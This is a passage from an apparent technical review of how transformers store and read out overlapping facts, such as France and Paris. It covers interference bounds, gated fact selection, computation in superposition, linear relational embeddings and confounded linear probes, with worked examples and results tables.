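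Detecting compound words is also a different task from storing France and Paris in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *representational superposition* for compressing features the model has already computed so that later layers can recover them. They expect this in the residual stream and inside attention heads. The compound-word neurons are an example of *computational superposition*, in which a layer computes more features than it has neurons. Interference is harder to analyse in this case because it passes through a nonlinear function, and Gurnee and colleagues say they understand computational superposition less well.

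## Small transformers that select one fact from overlapping ones

A small transformer can learn to store several facts about a subject in one vector and pass on only the fact that a prompt asks for. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proved that this takes few dimensions and found a similar mechanism in trained networks. The heads in Pythia-2.8b mostly add up evidence instead, so selection is a second way for a model to answer "France" without also answering "Paris". But the facts in these experiments were random, so one fact about a subject did not help predict the others.

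### How large interference gets

If every active feature has value 1, the error in reading a feature is the sum of the cosines between its direction and those of the other active features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4,096, or ±0.016. With ten other features active, the positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the total is typically about √10 times the size of a single error, or 0.05. This is small compared with the reading of 1 that an active feature gives.

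If all ten features instead have a cosine of 0.3 with the target, their contributions add up to an error of 3.0. A text about ten aspects of French life that never mentions Paris could then give a Paris reading three times as high as a text about Paris alone. Sparsity does little to prevent this error because related features tend to be active together. The overlap is useful only if Paris is nearly always present in such texts, because the interference is then constructive.

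Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for when overlaps are too large. Their method reads each feature with its own direction, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. If all directions have length 1 and features are either 0 or 1, the method identifies the active features in every combination of up to k only if each feature meets one condition. Its k largest positive cosines with other features, plus the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative ones, must add up to less than 1. For example, a feature fails when k is 4 if it has four neighbours with a cosine of 0.3. When all four are active and the feature is not, its reading is 1.2, which is higher than its reading of 1 when it is active alone, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

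### What a linear method can recover

A better reading vector can avoid some interference, as (0, 5/3) did for Paris in the worked example. Garg and colleagues proved that when at most k of m features are active, a linear method of this kind can recover every feature to within a fixed error if the number of dimensions is of order k² log m.

The k² comes from the way errors add up. If every cosine is below 0.05, the total error stays below 0.5 with ten active features. About 22,000 dimensions are enough to achieve this for a million features, by the earlier argument about random signs.

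Garg and colleagues also proved that no choice of writing and reading vectors does much better. Any linear method needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions. A nonlinear method can work with on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, for example by searching for the smallest set of feature values that would produce the activation. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions a linear method needs, but only about doubles those a nonlinear method needs. Adding a constant and an activation function to a linear reader makes little difference, so a single layer of neurons has much the same limit.

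These bounds cover every combination of k features, so they don't assume that features are uncorrelated. They may be too strict for language, because a model doesn't need to handle combinations that never appear in text. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a looser limit, which lets the number of active features grow almost in proportion to the number of dimensions, but it assumes that features switch on independently.

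### Selecting a fact with a gate

Ravfogel and colleagues studied a task with N subjects and R relations, where each subject has one attribute for each relation. A transformer receives a subject and a relation and has to predict the attribute. The same attribute can answer different relations, so an attribute alone doesn't identify the relation.

The proof gives each attribute a code of 1s and −1s. A subject's vector consists of the codes for its R attributes, each in its own block of dimensions. For example, the vector for the Eiffel Tower might have the code for France in block 1, which holds the country, and the code for Paris in block 2, which holds the city. A relation's vector contains only a number that identifies the relation.

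The transformer then takes three steps:

1. Attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector. The MLP now receives all the codes and the number of the requested relation.
2. For each block, the MLP computes a penalty equal to twice the difference between the block's number and the requested number. The penalty is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for every other block.
3. The MLP replaces each entry v in a block with ReLU(v − penalty) − ReLU(−v − penalty), and adds up the blocks.

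With no penalty, the formula in step 3 returns v. With a penalty of 2 or more, both ReLUs receive a negative number and output 0. The table shows what happens when the prompt asks for the country, with France coded as (1, −1) and Paris as (1, 1).

| Block | Entry | Penalty | Input to first ReLU | Input to second ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country (France) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Country (France) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
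| City (Paris) | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| City (Paris) | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The two blocks sum to (1, −1), the code for France. With a prompt for the city, the penalties would be swapped and the output would be the code for Paris.

The ReLU is essential to this mechanism because a linear layer could only add a term that depends on the subject to one that depends on the relation, and the relation term would be the same for every subject. Attention can also provide the nonlinearity. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a version with no MLP and one attention head per relation. Each head reads a single block and attends to the subject only when the prompt specifies that head's relation.

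The construction needs 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions for N subjects and R relations. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153 dimensions. Doubling the number of subjects adds only six dimensions per relation. Each subject still needs its own vector, though, and the total number of parameters is similar to that of a network that stores the facts in its MLP.

Each block has only 72 dimensions for 4,096 possible attributes, so the codes within a block are in superposition. Two of them can have a cosine similarity as high as 0.75. This causes no interference between attributes because a subject has only one attribute per relation, so two codes are never active in the same block. France and Paris, which are active together, have separate dimensions. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues followed the same pattern when they had enough dimensions.

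### What trained networks learned

To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. Networks with at least 128 dimensions memorised every fact. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions is only eight per relation, so the trained networks must have packed the attributes much more tightly than in the proof.

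Other networks had subject vectors fixed at random values, so the other weights had to store the facts. With 16 relations, these networks needed 512 dimensions. As the number of subjects, N, grew from 128 to 32,768, the required dimension grew with log N for learned vectors, but roughly in proportion to N for fixed ones, or to √N if the MLP became wider along with the vectors.

Three tests examined the mechanism directly:

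- *Linear readout.* For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from a subject's vector to its attribute's vector. When the network had enough dimensions, the maps were almost perfect on subjects left out of the fitting. With fixed random vectors, they did no better than chance.
- *Changing one fact.* They used these maps to find the smallest change to a subject that would swap its attribute for one relation. The network usually gave the new attribute for that relation and kept its old answers for the others.
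- *Freeze and swap.* They froze the trained network, invented a new set of random facts, and used the maps to calculate subject vectors that would encode them. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly without any further training.

The last test is the strongest evidence for a general selection mechanism, because an MLP that had memorised the old facts could not have answered questions about new ones. The second test shows that facts about a subject can be changed separately, at least when the facts are random and the network has enough capacity.

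### What happens when dimensions run out

With too few dimensions, the blocks have to overlap, and the network starts to mix up facts about the same subject. The table shows results for 16 relations.

| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of errors that were another fact about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% |
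| Fixed | 256 | 55% | 39% |

With 48 dimensions, the network gave an average probability of 36% to the correct attribute and 34% to the subject's other attributes combined. Choosing one of those other attributes is like answering "Paris" when asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. If wrong answers were random, only 0.37% of them would be another attribute of the same subject.

These errors differ from a language model confusing one capital with another, although Ravfogel and colleagues compare the two. In that confusion, the model would give an attribute similar to the right one or the attribute of a similar subject. With 48 dimensions, each of these two mistakes made up only about 3% of errors. They could be more common in language models, where capitals share a role and may therefore have similar directions.

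Questions that chain several facts, such as the two-step question "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is?", need much more capacity to answer directly. In one construction, the subject's vector stores the answer to every possible chain of k steps, which takes on the order of Rᵏ log N dimensions. Another construction uses short vectors but needs an MLP whose width grows with NR. If the network can write down each intermediate answer, it needs only on the order of R log N + k dimensions, because it can look up a new vector at every step. In experiments with 256 dimensions, networks that wrote down intermediate answers were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations. When networks had to answer directly, accuracy fell sharply as steps and relations were added.

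These experiments leave out relationships like the one between France and Paris. In real data, the city determines the country, so a network could store only "Paris" and work out "France" from it. It could also use a shared "French" component for both. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their facts have no such correlations, and they expect the best geometry for real facts to reflect correlations instead of storing each fact independently.

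### Reading answers from pretrained models

If pretrained models store attributes in this way, a linear map should recover a subject's attributes from the residual stream. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, using 42 relations and 4,610 entities. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the model's representation of the subject to the output vector for the first token of the answer. They tested the probe on new subjects and compared its output with every token in the vocabulary.

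The table gives averages over the five models, using the best layer for each. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the correct token's rank, so a token in second place counts as 0.5.

| Type of subject | Mean reciprocal rank | Correct token ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 0.55 | 48% |
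| Films | 0.44 | 38% |

The best layer was usually in the second half of the network. When the subject was a person, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, so the models seem to add information about the subject as they process it. The probes did about as well on facts from Wikipedia that the models already knew. They ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

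These probe scores show that many attributes are linearly readable, but not that the models use a gate to select them or store them separately. For example, the relations for people included both city and country of birth, and a probe for the country could succeed by reading the city.

### Computing with more features than neurons

Selecting a fact is one example of a nonlinear computation on overlapping features. The more general question is whether a layer can compute more such functions than it has neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied a simple case, the absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They chose it because a network can't compute it without its ReLUs. Ravfogel and colleagues' proof uses the same formula to calculate the gate's penalty.

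In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied the harder task of detecting every pair of features that are active together. If "French" and "capital" were features, for example, that pair would identify Paris. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. They designed a layer that approximately detects all the pairs among m sparse features, using a number of neurons that grows as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. It works even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

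This kind of saving has limits. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) that, for a broad class of problems, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need at least a few thousand neurons and about 20 million parameters. They describe their methods as suited to cases where very few features are active at once, because the resources required grow exponentially with the number of active features.

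*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a stored vector needs so that a separate unit for each pair of features can read it correctly. Each unit adds the readings of its two features and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Without interference, the total is 0, 1 or 2, so a natural threshold is 1.5. For ten active features out of a million, the paper's approximate formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, depending on the threshold and how strictly one counts errors.

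The calculation assumes random feature directions and a random set of active features, so it doesn't cover related concepts. In the earlier example, France and Paris had a cosine of 0.8. A text about Lyon gives readings of 1 for France and 0.8 for Paris. These add up to 1.8, so the unit for this pair would wrongly indicate that both are present. Raising its threshold to 2.7 would fix the error, because the total is 3.6 when both are present. But a threshold chosen for one pair won't remove interference from other related features.

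### A network that only seemed to compute in superposition

A proof that a layer can compute in superposition doesn't show that training will produce such a layer. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a network that seemed to be an example. It had 50 neurons but appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features, and its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest.

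*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the network's design. The network stored its inputs as random directions that were not quite orthogonal, and a connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Each output therefore included some interference from other inputs. The neurons could reduce the loss by correcting this interference, even if they computed no more than 50 ReLUs.

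Bhagat and colleagues rewrote the task to control the size of this extra part. When they removed it, the network no longer did better than one that computes half the functions and ignores the others. Making it larger increased the network's advantage, up to a point. A network trained with the extra part also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the connection. With the usual squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the rest. When they instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network computed all 100 about equally well. Its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half the functions.

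Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. When the researchers moved one feature's neuron values onto another feature's combination, the second feature always had the strongest output. This is good evidence that small networks can learn to compute in superposition. But the features were independent, and only about two were active at a time. Two features that share neurons would interfere much more often if they usually occurred together.

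### Error correction in language models

In a deep network, small amounts of interference can build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore added error-correcting layers to their design. With these, a network of width d can imitate a sparse circuit of width about d^1.5, again ignoring logarithmic factors. These layers have to remove interference without removing real features, so they should respond more strongly to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

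Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this pattern in language models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They rotated the residual stream towards a chosen direction at an early layer and measured how much a late layer changed. Small rotations had little effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. They then compared this angle for each of two directions with the angle for mixtures of the two.

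An exponent p summarises the comparison. Let a and b be the parts of a change that lie along the two directions, and let A and B be the amounts needed along each direction alone. A mixture has a large effect once

(a/A)ᵖ + (b/B)ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, mixtures work as well as single directions. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, as error correction predicts.

The researchers tested three kinds of direction that might correspond to features. Contrastive directions are average differences between prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The other two kinds came from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers.

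| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean exponent p |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
| MELBO | 2.21 |
| Average differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, but the effect is small. By the formula above, an exponent of 2.42 means an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 6% larger than a change along either one to produce the same result. True feature directions might show a larger effect. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from the features.

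Other mechanisms could explain the results. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that models may have learned a general robustness to small changes, or may return unusual activations to their normal range.

The researchers also left out the concepts most likely to overlap, excluding 210 of the 528 possible pairs of contrastive directions because their cosines were 0.1 or more. The method has to make the two directions orthogonal before mixing them, which would distort directions that were close together. If France and Paris have similar directions in these models, the experiment can't show whether the models correct the interference between them.

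## Linear maps that read a capital or a country from a representation

A single linear map can often take a language model's representation of "France" and return "Paris". But Chughtai and colleagues thought a linear method was unlikely to disentangle such pairs. Their example was the linear relational embedding (LRE), which Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues applied to transformers in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). In later tests, the maps often returned the correct capital, but there was little sign that they read the capital separately from everything else the model associates with the country.

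### Building a map from the model's derivatives

An LRE covers one relation, such as "has the capital". Its input, s, is the residual stream at the subject's last token, partway through the model. Its output is an estimate of o, the final residual stream at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. The model computes o from s through many nonlinear layers, which together form a function F. The LRE approximates F with one matrix and one constant vector.

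Hernandez and colleagues didn't train this map. They calculated it from the model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each entry of o for a small change in each entry of s. If W is the Jacobian at a subject s₀, then for similar subjects

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

This is the many-dimensional version of approximating a curve by its tangent. An approximation calculated for France might fit Kenya badly, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples. When they calculated W and b for each example, they put the other seven in the prompt as solved examples, which made the model more likely to answer with a capital.

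The averaged map responds too weakly to a change of subject. Between one country and another, the model's output changed about four times as much as W predicted. Hernandez and colleagues put this down to the normalisation steps in a transformer, which rescale vectors. They corrected for it by multiplying W by a constant β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

For the language model GPT-J, using β = 2.25 instead of β = 1 for every relation raised the average share of cases in which the map gave the same answer as the model from 43% to 59%.

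### Faithfulness and causality

*Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's, whether or not the answer is true.

*Causality* measures whether the map, run backwards, can change the model's answer. Suppose the aim is to make the model answer "Rome" when the prompt asks for the capital of France. Let o be the final state for France and o′ the final state for Italy. The researchers add

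Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the representation of France and let the model's own layers continue from there. The edit succeeds if "Rome" becomes the top prediction. In practice they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W, because the weak ones mostly add noise.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, leaving out facts that the model got wrong. For 48% of the relations, they found a map that recovered the model's answer for most subjects. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J.

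| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country to currency | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| City to country | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark to country | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company to chief executive | 0.06 | 0.31 |

GPT-J correctly predicted the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its predictions more than 6% of the time. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

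The scores for capitals are high, but each map is tested on only 16 countries, because the dataset has 24 for this relation and eight are used to build the map. Both measures also use only the first token of an answer, so "University" counts as correct for many different universities. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) adds that faithfulness can be inflated when the model and the map both repeatedly return the same default token.

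Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps on prompts designed to mislead the model. A typical prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then starts the same sentence again. GPT-J almost always continued with the false answer, and the true answer was its top prediction on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts covering many relations. An LRE applied to the subject's last mention ranked the true answer first on 54% of them. The maps can therefore recover a fact that the model isn't about to output.

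### Why some relations suit linear maps

Linear maps tend to work better for relations whose subjects and answers often appear together in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted these co-occurrences for 24 relations. In OLMo-7B, a relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82, while the correlation for how often the subjects appeared at all was 0.66. Causality was usually above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. This threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps at that stage.

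Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given examples, but the linear map's causality score was 44%. So a model can answer accurately about a relation without having a good linear map for it. Pairs that occur together most often, such as France and Paris, are the most likely to have one. This suggests that frequent co-occurrence alone does not make linear methods fail.

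Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a predictor of linear decodability that doesn't use the relation. They used Jacobians taken under the neutral prompt "… is known for" to list the words that set each subject apart from others of its type. For Russia, these include "vodka" and "Kremlin". They then checked how high the model's answer to a question about the relation ranked on this list. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, compared with 0.46 for co-occurrence counts. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

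Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a linear map works well when the subject's representation already makes the answer prominent. The method is poor at predicting how well a map will work when there are very few or very many possible answers. For example, the maps did better than predicted for the universities people attended, but the model's own answer was just "University" for 54 of 91 people.

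### A country determines its capital

A map from countries to capitals can work well even if the model doesn't store capitals at the layer the map reads. Each country has one capital, so if the map itself contains a table of capitals, the representation only has to identify the country.

Suppose a model represents France as (1, 0) and Italy as (0, 1). A matrix whose first column is the output vector for "Paris" and whose second column is the output vector for "Rome" maps each country to its capital. It would score 100% on faithfulness even though the representation has no features for cities. The same construction works for 200 countries in 4,096 dimensions, as long as no country's vector is a weighted sum of the others. It would work equally well if the capitals were shuffled, so the ability to return the right city can come entirely from the matrix.

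A map W built from eight countries can contain the capitals of other countries if the model's later layers look up capitals, because W is a derivative of those layers. A linear regression fitted to eight examples doesn't use that derivative, and it did worse in the tests by Hernandez and colleagues. Their best layer for reading capitals in GPT-J was layer 3 of 28, so the map approximates about 25 layers, in which the model could look up the capital.

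The causality test can't settle the matter either. In the two-country example, the edit that should turn "Paris" into "Rome" is

W⁻¹(r − p) = (−1, 1)

Adding it to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which is Italy. The model then answers "Rome", so the edit counts as a success, but it has changed the country along with the capital. The model would presumably answer "Italian" if asked about the language. Hernandez and colleagues intended the edited vector to approximate the representation of the other subject, and they compared their results with those from replacing the whole representation. A causality score of 0.99 shows that the map finds directions the model uses, but not that it can change a capital without changing the country's other attributes.

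Landmarks are closer to the case that Chughtai and colleagues had in mind, because the Eiffel Tower is in both France and Paris. A map that reads the country has to return France and not Paris. The faithfulness score for this map in GPT-J was only 0.36. This fits their doubts, though we can't tell from the score whether the wrong answers were cities. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the model stores the country separately from the city, since a map could read the city and convert it to the country.

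### Maps that work for one another's relations

A map that is specific to one relation should fail when applied to another. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying every map to the subjects of every other relation. Their faithfulness scores compare the map's answer with the true answer rather than the model's, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores above.

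Most of the original 47 relations have little in common, and most maps worked best on their own relation. Christ and colleagues therefore built a larger set of 79 relations, many of them designed to overlap. In this set, groups of maps were interchangeable. Three maps return the gender that the model associates with a character trait, a university degree or an occupation. Each scored around 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation map did better on character traits than the map built for them.

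Another group contains maps that give a country for subjects such as cities, landmarks, foods, languages and ethnic groups. Relations with no property in common scored zero on each other's maps. The same grouping appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps extract broad properties, such as "the country linked to this", instead of precise relations. A few overlaps have a simpler cause. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "great" and "greatest" start the same way. Some expected groups didn't appear. For example, the maps for age-related relations did not work on one another's relations.

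The country group is weaker evidence about France and Paris than it may seem, because all its maps return countries. Their being interchangeable shows that a map for the origin of a dish isn't specific to dishes or to origins, but it doesn't show that the maps mix up countries with capitals. For a person born in Kenya who is now a citizen of Canada, two maps that extracted the same broad property would return the same country for birthplace and citizenship, and one answer would be wrong. Most foods and landmarks are closely linked to only one country, so the dataset rarely requires the maps to distinguish between two.

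The maps can also be compressed heavily. Each one in GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 of them have about 788 million parameters. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, which builds all the maps from shared parts. It represents the subject, the relation and the output in a few dimensions each and combines them through one small block of numbers. A network with 100, 8 and 100 dimensions, for example, has about 930,000 parameters. Networks with fewer than a million parameters had a higher average faithfulness than the Jacobian maps, which scored 0.41.

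This comparison favours the networks, because they were trained on the true answers to thousands of facts, while each Jacobian map used eight examples. On facts held out from the 79 relations, the networks averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer. Some of the compression may therefore come from memorising answers. Shared properties can't fully explain the compression either, since the original 47 relations compress well despite having little in common.

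A network can also produce a map for a relation it wasn't trained on, but for ordinary relations this worked only when the new relation was so close to a training relation that their maps were already interchangeable. The average score on new relations was 0.96 when the relations were arithmetic, such as "plus 6" and "minus 13". A linear scheme can evidently produce precise, relation-specific maps when the relations form a regular series, but capitals, currencies and languages don't form one.

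### Canberra or Sydney

A fairer test of separation needs two relations with the same subjects and the same type of answer, such as a country's capital and its largest city. This pair only works for countries where the two cities differ. Rohweder and colleagues found 18 countries that appear in both relations in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, and the two cities differ in nine of them. For the other nine, a map that always returned the largest city would get the capital right.

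Rohweder and colleagues added more countries and kept the 22 for which OLMo-3-7B named both cities correctly. They split each LRE into its constant, b, and the part that depends on the subject, βWs, and recombined the parts. In the table, the constant comes from the relation in the column heading, while the subject part varies.

| Source of the subject part | Capitals correct, of 22 | Largest cities correct, of 22 |
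|---|---|---|
| The same relation | 12 | 12 |
| The other city relation | 12 | 8 |
| "… is known for" | 7 | 4 |
| "The official currency of … is the" | 6 | 5 |
| None (constant only) | 0 | 0 |

The capital map worked as well with the matrix for largest cities as with its own. The constant, which is the same for every country, must therefore contain most of what makes the map specific to capitals. The matrix supplies words related to the particular country, and even a matrix from a question about currency gives some of the right capitals.

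This resembles the way subject heads and relation heads add up evidence in Pythia-2.8b. For Australia, the matrix in an LRE might raise the scores of both "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the constant might raise the scores of capitals. The sum would then separate the two cities, even if the matrix alone does not.

The model answered correctly for all 22 countries, but the complete maps did so for only 12 in each relation. They were right for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset and five of the 13 added ones, which appear less often in text. Some of the wrong answers were places closely associated with the country. The maps returned "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and "Geneva" for Switzerland. For Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, they repeated the country's name. Such errors would be expected if the map reads a mixture of related concepts and its constant is sometimes too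 weak to pick out the right one.

The numbers are small, and scoring by first token adds some noise. "Delhi" counted as wrong because the expected answer began with "New", and a bare "N" counted as right for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. But when Rohweder and colleagues recalculated the constant 500 times using other countries, the results barely changed. The capital map averaged 10.7 correct answers with its own matrix and 9.7 with the other matrix.

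### Word forms need less help from the constant

For grammatical relations, an LRE can be nearly as faithful without its constant. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) removed the constant from LREs in GPT-J, leaving only Ws. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as "child" and "children" or "teach" and "teacher", the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness, compared with 95% for the full map. On other relations, including factual ones, it reached only 40%, compared with 61%.

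The pattern held in another model and in other languages. In Llama-7b, the matrix alone scored 56% on plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, compared with 68% for the full map. For the colours of objects, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full map 70%. The constant thus seems to matter more for knowledge about the world than for grammar, which agrees with the results for capitals.

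A matrix that turns "child" into "children" without an added constant must contain something specific to plurals, so plurals are the best example here of a linear map that carries the relation as well as the subject. When Xia and Kalita checked whole words at a fixed layer, the matrix gave the full plural in 42 cases and never just the stem. The evidence is weaker for some other forms. For nouns ending in "-ness", the matrix gave the full word in seven cases and only the stem in 35. Returning the stem is closer to copying the input than to applying a relation.

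### How the conjecture stands

Linear maps return a country's capital in most of the cases tested, and in the hardest test they distinguish the capital from the largest city for about half of the countries. Chughtai and colleagues' doubt about linear methods is therefore too strong if it concerns reading facts from a representation. It is better supported if it concerns disentangling them, because the maps for different relations share much of their content. The high causality scores for capitals would also appear if the edits simply exchanged one country for another.

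Some of the failures may also come from how Hernandez and colleagues estimated their maps, since an average of eight Jacobians is a rough approximation. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to reproduce a model's probabilities for a few possible answers, using only its representation of the text before the question. The classifiers found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed. For questions about the tense of a sentence, they matched the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B almost exactly but those of Gemma 2 2B much less closely. The results also depended on the wording of the question.

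The probes that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on thousands of entities likewise recovered many attributes that eight examples might not reveal. A low LRE score, such as 0.36 for landmarks, is therefore poor evidence that no linear map would work. But a trained map can more easily reach the right answer through a related concept, such as by reading the country to predict the language. A high score from a trained map is no better evidence than a high LRE score that the model represents the two concepts separately.

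## Linear probes and interventions on the attributes of cities

A linear probe can often read a city's country from a language model's activations, but changing the part of the activation that carries the country tends to change the model's answers about the city's other attributes too. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested both the probes and the interventions on Llama2-7B in *RAVEL*. The probes predicted the right country for 78% of the cities left out of training. The researchers then identified the part of the activation that linear classifiers need to predict the country, and replaced it with the same part from another city. The model switched to the other city's country in 56% of cases, but kept its answers about other attributes, such as language, in only 38%.

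A probe for one feature can respond to another even when their directions are at right angles, so this kind of response doesn't show that the model stores country and language in overlapping directions.

### A probe for France that responds to Paris

Suppose a model represents France and Paris with orthogonal directions of length 1. The dot product of the activation with each direction is then that feature's value plus noise, meaning everything else in the activation, including interference from other features. Let both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the noise in each dot product be independent, with variance s.

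A least-squares probe for France gives the France reading a weight f and the Paris reading a weight g, and chooses them to minimise the average squared error. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives

(1 + s)f + 0.9g = 1

0.9f + (1 + s)g = 0.9

The solution depends on the noise:

| Noise variance | Weight on France | Weight on Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 |
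| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 |

The probe uses the Paris reading only when there is noise. The reading then serves as a second measurement of France, because the two features usually rise and fall together. At a noise variance of 1, the lowest possible error is 0.5 for a probe that uses only the France direction and 0.37 for one that also uses the Paris direction.

On texts where the two features are uncorrelated, the mixed probe's error is 0.69, while the France-only probe's is still 0.5. A test set drawn from the same texts as the training data would show only the benefit of mixing.

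Less noisy activations don't always solve the problem, because many probes penalize large weights. Adding the penalty s(f² + g²) to the squared error of a noise-free probe gives the same two equations.

Another common probe takes the average activation over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it. If nine in ten texts about France mention Paris and no other texts do, this difference is 1 along the France direction and 0.9 along the Paris direction. More data only makes the estimate of this mixture more precise. The method matters for safety because researchers have used it to find directions that steer a model's behaviour or control its refusals, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*

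*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary linear probes with probes trained to detect correlated features, which accompany a concept but aren't necessary for it. It gives evidence that ordinary probes often classify examples accurately while relying heavily on such features.

### The cost of separating overlapping directions

In the worked example at the start, separating France from Paris required a longer reading vector, which also magnifies noise. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, the shortest vector that reads one without the other has squared length 1/(1 − c²), and it multiplies the noise variance by the same factor. This factor is about 2.8 at the example's cosine of 0.8, 5.3 at 0.9, and 50 at 0.99.

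Adding more features to the cluster makes this only somewhat worse. If ten features all have cosines of 0.9 with each other, reading one without interference from the rest multiplies the noise variance by 9.0. The factor never exceeds 10, however many features there are, because at least a tenth of each direction's squared length is orthogonal to all the others.

Overlap and correlation are much harder to deal with together. If the cosine and the correlation are both 0.9 and the noise variance is 1, the output of the least-squares probe for France rises by 0.396 when France rises by 1 and by 0.387 when Paris does, so the probe hardly distinguishes the two. But its error is only 0.26, compared with 0.84 for the best probe that does not respond to Paris, so choosing between them by accuracy would favor the probe that mixes the features.

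Garg and colleagues show that linear probes can read every feature well even when all the feature directions are almost parallel. To construct such features, they start with nearly orthogonal vectors and add the same long vector to each. For the probes, they add a different long vector to the same nearly orthogonal vectors. The two long vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so they contribute very little to any reading. But if the feature and probe vectors all have lengths close to 1, probes can read the features accurately only when different features have nearly orthogonal directions.

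### Features that never come apart

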